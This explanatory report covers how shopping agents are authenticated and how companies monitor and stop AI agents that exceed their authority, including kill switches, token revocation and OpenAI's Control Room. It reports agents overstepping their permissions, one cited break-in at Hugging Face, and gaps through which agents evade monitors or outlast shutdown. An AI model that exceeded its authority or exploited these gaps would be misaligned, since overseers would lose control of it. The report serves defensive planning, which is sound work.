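Before Ana leaves, the agent drafts two open mandates, which state what it may buy and how it may pay. A "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary code rather than an AI model, shows them to Ana for her signature. The mandates include the agent's public key, so another agent that copied them couldn't use them. AP2 also accepts mandates signed by an approved agent provider instead of the user. In that case the shop has only the provider's word that Ana agreed.

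The agent now requests the shop's suitcase page. It adds to the request a signature, a note of what the signature covers and when it expires, and the web address where the agent's provider publishes its public keys. The shop fetches the keys from that address and checks the signature. A valid signature proves that someone holding a private key that matches one of those public keys signed the request. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request.

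The draft also allows an agent to sign only the shop's domain name. Anyone who captures such a request can reuse its signature on any page of the shop until the signature expires, and the draft recommends a limit of 24 hours. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay, which both build on Web Bot Auth, also require a nonce, a value that the agent may use only once. In *Securing agentic commerce*, Lohe and Allen describe how Cloudflare makes the checks for a shop. Cloudflare finds the agent's key in the card network's directory, confirms that the signature is current and the nonce is new, reads a tag that says whether the agent is browsing or paying, and verifies the signature.

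The sources don't yet agree on which tag an agent's signature should carry. Lohe and Allen say it should be `agent-browser-auth` or `agent-payer-auth`, but their own sample request uses `web-bot-auth`. The newer draft by Meunier and Major requires `web-bot-auth` and lets a website discard signatures with any other tag, so a shop that followed it strictly could turn away an agent that Visa had approved. Lohe and Allen promised to keep the card networks' protocols aligned with Web Bot Auth, but a shop should still test its software with a real registered agent.

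When the agent has chosen a suitcase at €110, the shop sends it a signed checkout listing the goods and the price. The agent signs two closed mandates, one for the goods and one for the payment. Both contain a hash of the checkout, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the price. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is a shopping standard that works with AP2. Under its *AP2 Mandates*, the agent's platform also includes the shop's signature in what it signs, so neither side can later swap in a different offer.

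The agent sends the payment mandates to a credential provider, the company that holds Ana's payment details. The provider checks the mandates against her limits and returns a payment credential. The agent passes this to the shop with the checkout mandates. The shop confirms that the hash matches its offer and that the suitcase fits Ana's instructions. Its payment processor checks that the credential is for this purchase. The agent then receives one receipt for the checkout and another for the payment.

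| Signed item | Who signs | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web request | The agent, with a key its provider publishes | The request came from a holder of that key | Whether the agent is honest or acting for Ana |
| Open mandates | Ana, or an approved agent provider | The signer set these limits for this agent | Whether the limits capture what Ana wanted |
| Checkout | The shop | The shop offered these goods at this price | Whether the goods match their description |
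| Closed mandates | The agent | The agent accepted this offer | Whether someone had manipulated the agent |
| Payment receipt | The payment processor | The processor accepted or rejected the payment | Whether the suitcase arrived |

If Ana had stayed at her desk, she could have approved the final checkout herself. The agent would not have needed open mandates, and the shop would have had better evidence that she wanted this particular suitcase.

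AP2 treats a shopping agent as a potential attacker, because a language model controls it, and requires ordinary code to make every check. But the rule against using the same open mandates for several purchases is an instruction to the agent, which must wait for a rejection before presenting them again. A manipulated agent could ignore this rule. It would be safer for the credential provider to record which mandates it has already honoured, and a bank considering AP2 should ask whether its provider does this. The current version also doesn't cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, so Ana's agent couldn't use AP2 to hand the suitcase search to a second agent.

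### Looking up who is behind the agent

The address in a signed request leads to a list of keys, but the shop may not recognize the domain name. A registry is supposed to connect the agent to a company that somebody has checked. Visa and Mastercard each run a directory of registered agents. Mastercard tells merchants that the card networks have vetted these agents and that the agents follow network rules.

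The registry's entry checks matter more than the cryptography. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* tells merchants that validating a signature ensures that a request "comes from a trustworthy source". The signature alone can't establish that, so the merchant relies on whatever Visa checked before it approved the agent. According to Lohe and Allen, Cloudflare planned a setting that would let every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard past a shop's other bot defences. With that setting on, a registered agent that someone had manipulated would face fewer checks than an unregistered one. Mastercard's advice to keep normal fraud detection running is safer.

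Other organisations want to verify the company behind an agent as well as its software. Biometric Update's *Agents are going rogue* reports that the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation proposes a credential that traces an agent to a verified person in a verified organisation. It also reports that Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, compares agent identity to the browser padlock, which made people willing to type card numbers into unfamiliar websites. The analogy also suggests a limit of agent identity, because fraudsters' websites have padlocks too. The padlock shows which domain you've reached over an encrypted connection, but you still have to decide whether its owner is honest.

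### Vouched and its rivals

Vouched launched Agent Checkpoint, its main product for websites, in February 2026. It detects agents, enforces the shop's rules and checks whether a person authorised the agent. For that check, the agent carries a signed credential that names the person, lists permitted actions and expires. In the example on Vouched's website, a customer called Maya gives her agent permission for one hour to browse, fill a cart and check out.

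The credential follows KYA-OS, a specification that Vouched wrote and donated to an industry group in March 2026. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* describes three levels of conformance. The lowest works with login tokens that companies already use, and the specification requires full credential-based delegation and revocation only from the second level up. A product that "supports KYA-OS" may therefore lack full delegation and revocation, so a buyer should ask which level it meets.

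At the launch, Vouched said AI agents made up between 0.5% and 16% of all incoming traffic across its customers. Biometric Update's *Scramble is on to counter agentic AI gold rush with security, transparency* repeated the figure and attributed it to the company, without an independent check. On its website, Vouched instead gave the same range for agents "logging in through human credentials". That is a much narrower group, since many agents browse without logging in, so the same range is unlikely to fit both.

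Whichever reading is right, Vouched gave no average, number of customers or counting method. The top of the range is 32 times the bottom, so one unusual website could account for the 16%. The claim is reasonable evidence that some sites get a noticeable number of agents, but a shop can't use it to estimate its own agent traffic. It would learn more by running a detector for a month, and Vouched offers detection free.

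Vouched has more recently claimed that agent traffic grew 2.4 times in 30 days, based on data dated June 2026. At that rate traffic would multiply more than 36,000 times in a year, so the month was probably exceptional, or Vouched had added customers during it. The company also says its public registry, KnowThat.ai, lists over 70,000 agents. That count doesn't show how many of them are active or how many shops consult the registry before admitting an agent.

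The rivals cite larger numbers, but these are even weaker evidence of use. Forestell cites more than 175 million merchant locations that accept Visa cards, but he doesn't say how many check agents' signatures. Cloudflare (2025) announced that its work with the card networks would let agents shop at "millions of merchants". Both figures describe potential reach. A count of purchases in which a merchant verified an agent's signature would be far more informative, but none of the three companies gives one with these claims.

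### Refusing an agent and withdrawing its access

A shop can refuse an agent at once by blocking the address where its keys are published. The agent's operator can return with new keys at a new address, and Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this. Their protocol is for honest operators who want websites to recognise them.

Web Bot Auth has no mechanism for revoking a stolen key, so the agent's provider deletes the key from its list and waits for websites to fetch the list again. In the draft's example, websites may keep their copy for a day, so a thief could use the key for up to a day. Vouched advertises instant revocation, but this applies to the permissions a person has granted an agent. If Maya withdraws her agent's permission to check out, a shop using Vouched should refuse the next attempt, but the agent can still visit shops that don't check permissions.

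None of this catches an agent that doesn't identify itself. Biometric Update reports that Spain's data protection agency was notified of a breach in which an AI agent allegedly searched for weaknesses, logged in and altered personal data. An attacker running such an agent has no reason to sign its requests. The shop can't assume an unsigned request is malicious either, since most web requests, including those from people, are unsigned. It must rely on detection software and its ordinary defences.

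### Privacy, gatekeepers and small developers

Signing makes an agent easier to track. Meunier and Major acknowledge that their protocol reduces anonymity, and they advise against giving an agent a key tied to one person because websites could use it to track that person. The card networks, however, want shops to recognise the customer. Mastercard's *Preparing for Agentic Commerce* tells merchants to test whether they can link an agent to a customer's account and apply loyalty benefits and "personalized pricing". Ana may welcome the loyalty points, but a shop that recognises her could also charge her more.

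The protocols' designers have partial answers. AP2 requires the agent to show each party only the parts of a mandate that party needs. If Ana's €120 limit is in the payment mandate, the credential provider can check it without the shop learning that she would have paid €10 more. According to Pauly (2026), an IETF working group considered a proposal in February 2026 for pseudonymous keys, which would let a website check a signature without learning who signed. This would help an agent that only reads pages, but it would help less at the checkout, where Ana has to give a delivery address anyway.

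The objection about gatekeepers is harder to answer. Web Bot Auth needs no central authority in principle, since anyone with a domain can publish keys and start signing, but a shop still has to decide whose keys to trust, and it will probably leave that to a company it already pays. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes an application form for operators who want recognition as a signed agent or verified bot. Mastercard promotes a set-up in which the shop's content delivery network, the service that delivers its pages, lets through agents Mastercard has approved and blocks "untrusted traffic". A few companies could decide which agents can shop on much of the web, although no law gives them that role.

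Small developers have the most to lose from strict checks. Mastercard says that agents people run for themselves, such as OpenClaw, won't carry the card networks' credentials. Shops also have a financial reason to be strict. In an illustrative example from Vouched, blocking a real buyer's agent loses $129 of revenue and admitting a rogue one loses $9,400. On those figures, a shop that couldn't tell unknown agents apart should block them all if more than about one in 74 was rogue. *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2025) reports that workshop participants expected platforms to demand strict identification too if they have to bear the losses.

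Visa replies that its protocol is open and builds on existing web standards. That helps a developer write the software, but the agent still needs Visa's approval to count as trusted. KYA-OS is better in principle because it lets organisations verify an agent without a prior arrangement, though a shop must still choose to accept KYA-OS credentials. Meunier and Major add that their draft gives websites no grounds for treating unsigned visitors worse than before. A shop that accepted this could let Ana's home-made agent find the suitcase and fill the cart, then ask Ana to pay through the ordinary checkout.

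## Noticing that an agent has exceeded its authority

An agent can pass every identity check and still do something its company never wanted. Suppose Ana's flight-booking agent has a valid login and a company payment card. If it starts ordering computers, the shop and the bank may find nothing wrong. Detection software is supposed to catch this by collecting records of what agents do, picking out suspicious actions, and then alerting someone or blocking the next step.

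An agent can exceed its authority without exceeding its permissions. The Cloud Security Alliance counts an agent's use of permissions beyond what the company intended for a task as a scope violation. Software can check what an agent is permitted to do, but it often can't check what the company intended because nobody has written that down.

### What the software can observe

Detection software can collect information inside the agent's program, on the network or on the endpoint. CrowdStrike's Falcon Guardian does all three. It uses hooks inside the program, which are points where the agent hands control to other software before continuing. It also inspects network messages between the agent, its models and its tools. CrowdStrike's sensor on the endpoint records the programs the agent runs and the files it opens.

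| Where the software looks | What it could record as the flight agent orders computers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hook inside the agent | Ana's request for a flight and some of the agent's actions | The model's replies, other actions, and agents that the hooks don't support |
| Network or gateway | The model's reply and the message to the shop | A model that runs on the laptop, and what the agent does there |
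| Endpoint sensor | The browser or script that the agent started | An agent that runs on another company's servers |

CrowdStrike is the source for most of the gaps listed for hooks and networks, but it names none for its own endpoint sensor. The endpoint gap matters because many companies use agents hosted by their software suppliers. CrowdStrike lists coverage of cloud workloads and managed AI platforms as "coming soon". The hooks also work only inside supported agents, such as Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, so a company that wrote its own flight agent can't assume the hooks will work with it.

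Guardian's main advantage is linking these records. For supported agents, an analyst can trace the computer order back to Ana's request for a flight. Without that link, the endpoint's log might show only a browser opening a shop's website, which Ana could have done herself.

In promoting its own system for storing and searching logs, CrowdStrike says agents generate "orders of magnitude more telemetry" than people or traditional applications. This is plausible, since an agent can make hundreds of calls while a person makes one, so a buyer comparing products should include the cost of storage.

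Some products also monitor an agent's reasoning, the text a model generates as it works towards an answer. JetStream compares this reasoning, and the messages between agents, with approved behaviour. But Ariel Assaraf, who runs the monitoring company Coralogix, told IT Brew that companies often can't tell why an agent did something. Connor Tabarrok of Equistamp, a startup that evaluates AI safety, noted reports that future models may stop reasoning in ordinary language. An agent's actions are more reliable evidence, because an order for computers, for example, is visible whatever reasoning preceded it.

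### Rules, patterns and a second model

The simplest way to judge an action is to compare it with written rules. A rule could let the flight agent contact only airlines and hotels, which would immediately block the computer order. Guardian similarly lets administrators specify which types of agent may run on company machines. Rules are fast, give the same answer every time and are easy to explain to an auditor, but someone has to anticipate the problem. Rules can also conflict. Assaraf describes an agent that must answer its user's question but must not access the personal data the answer depends on. The company has to specify which rule takes priority.

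Software can instead learn what an agent normally does and flag departures. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular suggests looking for sudden spikes in calls and unusually large data pulls. If the flight agent normally makes 50 calls an hour to six travel sites, a visit to a computer shop's site would stand out even without a rule against it.

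Unusual behaviour may still be authorised. The agent would also look odd on the day Ana books forty colleagues into a conference. A new agent has no history for comparison, and if an agent misbehaves from the start, the software may treat the misbehaviour as normal. Switching the agent to another model could suddenly change its usual behaviour.

The remaining method is to give the record to a second AI model and ask whether the action fits the task. This model could flag computers as unrelated to a trip to Lisbon without a rule or a history. But every judgement takes time and costs money, and the model may give different answers about the same action. It also reads text that an attacker may have written, and Tabarrok warns that monitors can become targets. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) reports that laboratories' own tests have found that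 monitors miss a substantial share of simulated misconduct.

### Valid permissions, wrong purpose

PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* points out that an agent that pays a supplier twice may do so with a real employee's login. Access controls check who is acting and what they may do, but not why. For example, a company might let its accounts agent pay approved suppliers up to €5,000 per invoice. If the agent pays a €3,000 invoice on Monday and again on Thursday, both payments go through because the login is valid, the supplier is approved and the amount is within the limit.

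The company could add a rule against paying the same invoice number twice. That works because the mistake is visible in the data. Other misuse is harder to distinguish from ordinary work. A support agent that reads a customer's record to answer a complaint makes the same database call as one that reads it because of an instruction in a malicious email. If the agent reads forty records on a normal day, one more won't look unusual.

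The difference is in what led to the call, as in Kyvvu's example of the customer record and the email. Straiker recommends checking context such as the user's original request, the content the agent retrieved, the model's earlier replies and the actions already taken.

Even the full sequence may not show who is at fault. If Ana asks a support agent for her neighbour's address, the agent is following its user's instructions and Ana is misusing it. CrowdStrike (2026) says that tools based on policies and logs can't distinguish a rogue agent from the person running it. A company needs to know which is responsible before it decides whether to fix the software or discipline the employee.

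### What CrowdStrike has shipped

CrowdStrike considers it hardest to detect an agent that goes astray without breaking a rule. On 4 November 2026 it announced Agent Insider Threat Detection, which would learn the normal behaviour of each agent and its owner. If the flight agent began visiting computer shops, the software would raise the risk score that CrowdStrike keeps for Ana and her machine. It would also start an investigation in which CrowdStrike's own AI agents compare records from endpoints, login systems and cloud services.

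The design therefore uses a learned pattern to flag suspicious behavior and AI models to judge it. CrowdStrike says the verdict arrives in seconds and its kill switch then ends the agent "immediately", but Alspach reports that its product chief, AJ Shipley, told reporters "a human makes that decision". The shared risk score could also be unfair to Ana, because it would rise even if her agent had acted against her wishes.

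The announcement describes all this in the present tense, but CrowdStrike's product page still listed the part that learns behaviour as "coming soon" in late November.

| Feature | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Finding agents on Windows and macOS, and controlling which may run | Available |
| Linking prompts to system actions, for supported agents | Available |
| Hooks inside supported agents | Available |
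| Using AI models to detect prompt injection and other attacks | Available |
| Inspecting AI traffic at a gateway | Available |
| Inspecting AI traffic on the endpoint | Available on Windows, early access on Mac |
| Investigations by several AI agents at once | Available |
| Agent Insider Threat Detection | Due by 31 January 2027 |
| Screening agents on CrowdStrike's own platforms for policy drift | Due between February and April 2027 |
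| Covering agents on cloud workloads and managed AI platforms | "Coming soon", no date |

CrowdStrike also lists a way to pause an agent mid-task among its available features. It applies to agents on CrowdStrike's own products, Charlotte AI and AgentWorks, so it wouldn't help with Ana's flight agent. In the announcement's small print, CrowdStrike sensibly advises buyers to base their decisions on features that are currently available.

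CrowdStrike claims to detect 99% of attacks made through prompts, with a delay of under 100 milliseconds. NAND Research's *CrowdStrike Falcon Guardian* repeats the figure but says that independent security teams still need to test the company's claims against real attacks. (NAND, an analyst firm, does paid work for technology companies, possibly including those it writes about.) The figure doesn't cover mistakes made without an attacker, such as an accounts agent paying an invoice twice.

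### How Straiker's Defend AI compares

Straiker uses its Ascend AI product to attack a customer's agents before they go into use. Its Defend AI product then monitors requests, tool calls and messages between agents for the same attack techniques, according to SecurityBrief. Straiker says it trained Defend AI on millions of real-world agent traces, which are step-by-step records of agents at work.

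Straiker's *Defend AI Runtime Security & Guardrails* advertises protection for coding agents, productivity agents and agents a company has built itself. Defend AI might therefore suit Ana's employer better than Guardian's hooks. CrowdStrike is strongest on laptops, where many customers already run its sensor and can see what an agent did to their files.

Both vendors emphasise attacks, but an agent can also exceed its authority by misunderstanding a request. Straiker says it looks for "allowed" tools combined in unintended ways, which is closer to that problem. A buyer could test either product by giving an agent an ambiguous task and checking whether the monitor detects when the agent does more than was asked.

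### A thousand false alarms a day

Unauthorised actions are probably rare, which makes even an accurate monitor hard to use. In a hypothetical company, agents take a million actions a day, ten of them unauthorised. The monitor catches 90% of the unauthorised actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, so each day it produces about 1,000 false alarms and nine correct ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
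|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Authorised actions | about 1,000 | about 998,990 | 999,990 |
| All actions | about 1,009 | about 998,991 | 1,000,000 |

The chance that an alert is real is the number of real alerts divided by the number of all alerts:

```
(10 × 0.9) / (10 × 0.9 + 999,990 × 0.001) ≈ 9 / 1,009 ≈ 0.9%
```

A higher catch rate barely changes this. Raising it from 90% to 99% would add about one real alert a day and remove no false ones. Reducing false alarms helps much more. Straiker claims a false-alarm rate 6 to 21 times lower for Defend AI. In this example, an improvement of that size would cut false alarms to between 48 and 167 a day, and 5% to 16% of alerts would be real. A buyer still needs to know the actual false-alarm rate, because a product can have a rate 21 times lower than a very poor one's and still be unusable.

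If every alert shut down an agent automatically, the company would interrupt legitimate work about a thousand times a day to catch nine problems. Half the alerts would be real only if the monitor wrongly flagged no more than about one authorised action in 111,000. Automatic blocking makes more sense where a mistake does little harm, as when the software holds a single payment until someone confirms it. Straiker similarly runs its guardrails continuously and reserves its kill switch for emergencies or cases of high confidence.

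Few companies automatically block agents that leave their assigned task. PYMNTS cites a January survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, in which only 11% had automatic blocking for such agents, while 38% held the action for human approval and 24% only recorded it. A company whose monitor produces many false alarms has good reason to keep a person involved, though PYMNTS presents the low figure for automatic blocking as a weakness.

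Human review also takes a lot of staff time. At five minutes per alert, reviewing 1,009 alerts a day would take 84 hours, enough work for ten or eleven people on eight-hour shifts. Reviewers would see about 111 false alarms for every real one, and some would probably start dismissing alerts without reading them properly.

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI began requiring staff to pause an agent's activity after an alert unless they identify it as a false alarm within 30 minutes, Scribner reports. This guards against slow reviewers, but it depends on having few alerts. In the invented company, 21 alerts would arrive every half hour and one reviewer could clear six, so the other 15 would lead to pauses. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is OpenAI's own assessment of one incident,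 made in hindsight.

Checking alerts twice raises the share that are real. If a slower, more careful model reviewed the 1,009 alerts, kept 90% of the real ones and dismissed 99% of the false ones, about eight real and ten false alerts would remain. CrowdStrike's investigations may work somewhat like this, but its announcement gives no error rates for them. The calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both rely on the same incomplete record, the second may repeat the first one's error.

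Buyers should also ask whether a vendor's false-alarm rate is per action or per task. Suppose the million actions belong to 5,000 tasks of 200 actions each. A monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of tasks would produce about five false alarms a day, compared with a thousand if it wrongly flags 0.1% of actions. The company can measure its own false-alarm rate by running the monitor for a few weeks without letting it block anything. It can also plant harmless violations to see how many the monitor catches.

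### How long companies take to notice

Delinea's survey found that 55% of organisations take a day or longer to detect an agent that has exceeded its scope. In the same survey, 87% of IT leaders said an AI tool or agent had accessed sensitive data beyond its intended scope in the past year. Biometric Update's coverage of the survey gives no sample size, and Delinea sells software meant to address this problem.

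WanAware's 26% figure is about measuring a rogue agent's impact within minutes, not noticing the agent. IT Brew gives no sample size for it. A company could notice the computer order immediately and still need an afternoon to find out what else the agent had bought.

A survey by Cequence, another security vendor, had more favourable results. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* reports that 32.2% of respondents could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, and 54.5% needed hours. The article equates seven organisations with 3.5%, which implies about 200 respondents. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control*, a further 8% would find the problem at a scheduled review and 4% only after measurable harm.

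These results are hard to reconcile with Delinea's. About 87% of Cequence's respondents said they could detect and contain an action within minutes or hours, while more than half of Delinea's needed at least a day just to detect one. Some respondents may have counted more than 24 hours as "hours", or the two vendors may have surveyed quite different companies. The Cloud Security Alliance's result falls between them, with 58% of organisations taking five hours or longer to detect and respond.

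Detection is probably slower than all these surveys suggest, because respondents can only time the violations they eventually noticed. The Cloud Security Alliance also found that 8% of respondents said their agents never exceed their intended permissions. Some of these respondents may have unusually well-behaved agents, but others may have no way of noticing violations.

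## Stopping an agent

Suppose an alert about Ana's flight agent is genuine, and someone at her company decides to stop the agent before it orders more computers. That person could block its access to the AI model, end its program, revoke its credentials, cut its network connection or isolate the whole machine. Vendors call several of these a "kill switch", although each leaves something running. The table includes Control Room, which OpenAI built for its own research and doesn't sell.

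| What the company cuts | What stops | What can carry on | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | New decisions from that model | The program, any scripts it started, a model stored on the laptop | CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch, OpenAI's Control Room |
| The running program | The agent's work on that machine | Copies elsewhere, orders already sent | Straiker's Agentic Kill Switch (suspends the session), CrowdStrike (promised) |
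| Credentials | New logins | Tokens that haven't expired, work that needs no login | JetStream's AI Kill Switch, Straiker, Microsoft's Entra Agent ID |
| The network | Messages to other systems | Changes to files on the machine | CrowdStrike (promised) |
| The machine | Everything on it | Agents and jobs on other machines | Nvidia's Sentry (aims to quarantine agents) |

TechRadar also lists Palo Alto Networks' Prisma AIRS and Cisco's AI Defense as products that can block an agent, without specifying what they cut.

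### Blocking the model

An agent that can't reach its model soon runs out of instructions, but its program keeps running, along with anything it has already started. If the flight agent wrote a script that orders fifty computers one at a time, the script can order all fifty without calling the model again. The agent also keeps its logins, and it may start making decisions again if its developer configured a backup model reached by another route.

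CrowdStrike's switch currently works by blocking the model at a gateway, which can withhold the model's replies but can't end a program on a laptop. In its launch press release, CrowdStrike says that a defender can terminate a rogue agent "where it runs", keep it from launching again and cut off its network access, and that the switch "starts on the endpoint". Further down, however, it says that the switch stops agents "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint". CrowdStrike has given no date for the endpoint version, EconoTimes reports.

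In a companion release on the same day, CrowdStrike (2026) argues that network-only tools "can't stop the action", because the agent carries it out on the endpoint, and that they "go blind" when an agent uses a local model. CrowdStrike is criticising its competitors, but the argument also applies to its own switch for as long as that switch works only at a gateway.

The two releases also differ on the scope of the block on relaunching, which covers a chosen machine or group of machines in one and applies "across the organization" in the other. The block is believable, since Falcon Guardian could already control which agents may run on Windows and macOS. But it has no effect until the program has ended, and the gateway doesn't end it, so an administrator would first have to close the flight agent by some other means.

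The gateway was still in pre-beta when Guardian launched on 1 September, according to EconoTimes' *Falcon Guardian Adds Runtime Controls to CrowdStrike’s AI Security Tools* (2026). By 3 November CrowdStrike had made it generally available and included it with Guardian at no separate charge. Customers can also connect another company's gateway. Either way, someone has to route each agent through the gateway before an emergency, and shadow agents are the least likely to have been routed through it.

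Rick Orloff, security chief at CrowdStrike's customer Everpure, says in the launch release that the switch "runs on the Falcon sensor we already have". That describes the promised endpoint version better than the one available at launch. On its blog, CrowdStrike (2026) describes the switch more accurately as "quick control over AI model access" and a foundation for wider containment.

OpenAI has explained its own version in more detail. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how Control Room works:

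1. A researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment, and the job's code requests a unique ID from Control Room.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system tells Control Room to terminate that ID, and the engines refuse its later requests.

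The shutdown therefore doesn't depend on the job's own code obeying a command. OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because research code changes often and varies between projects, whereas the engines share a small amount of central code. The research program may keep running after the cut-off, but it gets no more output from those engines, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. A company with a gateway has less control than OpenAI, because its agents may be able to reach a model without going through the gateway.

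OpenAI's design depends on each job using its own ID. An agent that used another job's ID could presumably continue. CIOL reports that OpenAI has published neither independent test results for Control Room nor a count of the jobs it has stopped by mistake.

### Ending the program

If the administrator ends the flight agent's program, the agent can take no further steps on that machine, even if its model is stored there. The operating system can end the program without the agent's cooperation. But a browser or script that the agent started may keep running, so the administrator has to end those as well. This is easier if the company runs the agent in a container, a closed-off environment with its own files and programs, because shutting down the container ends everything inside it.

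Ending the program doesn't cancel an order that the computer shop has already accepted. The administrator also can't end a program on someone else's server. If Ana's company rents the flight agent from a software supplier, the company has to use whatever stop button the supplier provides or cut off the agent's access to the company's own systems.

Straiker says it can suspend an agent's session, revoke its tools, freeze its memory or take a whole fleet of agents offline. Straiker (2026) claims to support "all enterprise coding agents and agent builder platforms". In *The Agentic Kill Switch*, Straiker's head of product is more cautious, saying that security teams can freeze memory "where supported" and that the right response depends on how the agent is built (Shah, 2026). Support for a platform might cover only some of these actions, so a buyer should test all four on each platform it uses.

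Shah also calls the product the industry's first AI kill switch, but JetStream had launched its own eight days earlier.

### Revoking credentials

JetStream revokes an individual agent's access. According to Help Net Security, the company maps each agent's permissions in what it calls an AI Blueprint, so that an administrator can withdraw the right ones without affecting other agents. The administrator can also restore them, which is useful after a false alarm and may make people quicker to revoke access. These capabilities are JetStream's own claims, and the method depends on a complete map. If an agent has picked up a forgotten API key, revoking its official permissions won't stop it from using that key.

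The agent's program also keeps running. Without credentials, it can't log in to the booking system, but it can still read public websites or delete files on Ana's laptop.

Salesforce's MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business applications, has a product called Agent Kill Switch. Scribner describes it as targeting the resources that agents need to keep running. Those could include models, tools or data, so a buyer should ask which ones the switch removes and what an agent could still do without them.

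A company may not need a special product to stop an agent. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert told IT Brew that companies should divide their agents into small groups and manage them with existing controls. If employees build agents on Amazon's Bedrock platform, for example, the company can give each agent an identity and use the platform's settings to limit or revoke its access. Microsoft's customers can disable an agent's identity in Entra.

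Disabling an identity keeps the agent from getting new tokens, but tokens it already has may still work. Many access tokens carry a signature and an expiry time, which the receiving system can check by itself. Suppose the flight agent's token expires at 09:30 and an administrator revokes it at 09:06. If the booking system checks only the signature and the expiry time, it will accept the token for another 24 minutes. At five calls a second, the agent could make 7,200 calls in that time.

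OAuth's revocation standard, RFC 7009, lets a program send the authorization server a request to cancel a token. The program may also hold a longer-lived refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens. Cancelling the refresh token prevents renewals. But the standard doesn't require the server to notify the service that accepts the access token, such as a booking system, so that service may keep accepting a cancelled token until it expires.

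Another OAuth standard, token introspection (RFC 7662), lets the booking system check with the authorization server whether a token is still active. Checking before every request lets it refuse the flight agent almost immediately after revocation, but this creates a lot of extra traffic and makes the booking system depend on the authorization server. A busy system may therefore store each result for a minute or so, which can delay revocation by that long. OpenAI made a similar compromise in Control Room, where the 35-second delay comes from stored authorization checks.

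The OpenID Foundation's framework for shared security signals lets the login service notify other systems when it ends a session or revokes access. The booking system then doesn't have to keep checking, but it has to support the framework and act on the message. A computer shop that has never dealt with Ana's employer is unlikely to be set up to receive these notifications.

| How the booking system checks the token | When it starts refusing the flight agent | Main drawback |
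|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry time only | 09:30 | Revocation has no effect until then |
| Introspection before every request | 09:06 | Extra traffic, and failure if the login service is down |
| Introspection, with answers stored for a minute | By 09:07 | A short gap after revocation |
| Shared signals | Soon after 09:06, if the message arrives | Both systems must support them |

Short-lived tokens are often the simplest way to stop an agent. Jim Sherlock of ProCircular recommends them to IT Brew as "a kind of ticking clock", so that agents don't run forever. With a five-minute token, the flight agent would lose access within five minutes of revocation even if the booking system checked only the expiry time. But the agent has to renew its token often, so an outage at the login service would soon stop agents that were working properly.

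### Blocking the network or the machine

An agent without a network connection can't reach an online shop, a booking system or a model in a data centre. It can still damage files on its own machine, and if its model runs locally, it can keep choosing files to delete.

CrowdStrike promises that a stopped agent will lose "its enterprise network access", but EconoTimes's description of the control now available doesn't include this. When the feature arrives, buyers should check whether it works away from the office. If it doesn't, an agent on Ana's laptop could still reach the shop through her home broadband.

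Isolating the whole machine is cruder, but the administrator doesn't need to know which program is misbehaving. If the machine is Ana's laptop, she loses an afternoon's work. If it's a server running forty agents, all forty stop. A copy of the flight agent on another server keeps running.

IT Brew reports that Nvidia's Sentry, which launched on 28 September 2026, is designed to monitor agents and quarantine those that leave their boundaries, with protection at the hardware level. The Indian Express reports that Nvidia unveiled an open-source platform that month, probably Sentry, to keep agents from breaking out of containment. Hardware controls are attractive because an agent that gains administrator rights on a machine might be able to disable ordinary security software.

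Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, wants real-time kill switches in future AI hardware, according to TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*. Whoever runs the data centre would presumably control such a switch. A business that rents its models might have to ask the operator to use the switch, and the operator would have other customers on the same machines.

### Sub-agents, restarts and queued jobs

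If a flight-booking agent has started a hotel-booking agent, stopping the first can leave the second running as a ghost agent. To stop both, the company needs a record of which agent started which.

Control Room partly avoids this problem by cutting off every model request under the same job ID, even if the job uses several models. Straiker's fleet control could stop both of Ana's agents at once. A Microsoft customer could do the same by disabling a blueprint, if both agents were made from it. But these broader controls can also stop agents that have done nothing wrong, such as a colleague's hotel agent.

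Killed agents can also come back, because companies often run important software under a supervisor program that restarts it after a crash. The supervisor may treat a deliberate stop as a crash and restart the flight agent within seconds. If an attacker's instructions are still in the agent's saved memory, the new copy may read them and continue ordering computers. This is a good reason to freeze the memory, which also preserves evidence.

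Other work may be waiting in a queue. The flight agent could have scheduled an email for noon, or submitted a job that runs on a supplier's server. Cancelling that job may only change its status to "cancelled" while the server finishes the work, so the administrator should check the result later.

For the flight agent, a thorough stop might go like this:

1. Disable the identities of the flight agent and any agents it started, so that they can't get new tokens.
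2. Turn off the supervisor and any scheduled runs.
3. End the agents' programs on every machine where they are running.
4. Cancel queued jobs and pending orders.
5. Watch for activity until the last token expires, at 09:30.

If the agent is deleting files, the administrator should end its program first and deal with the supervisor right after. Someone who has never practised these steps is likely to miss one, especially if different teams control the identities, the servers and the queues.

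### How many calls get through

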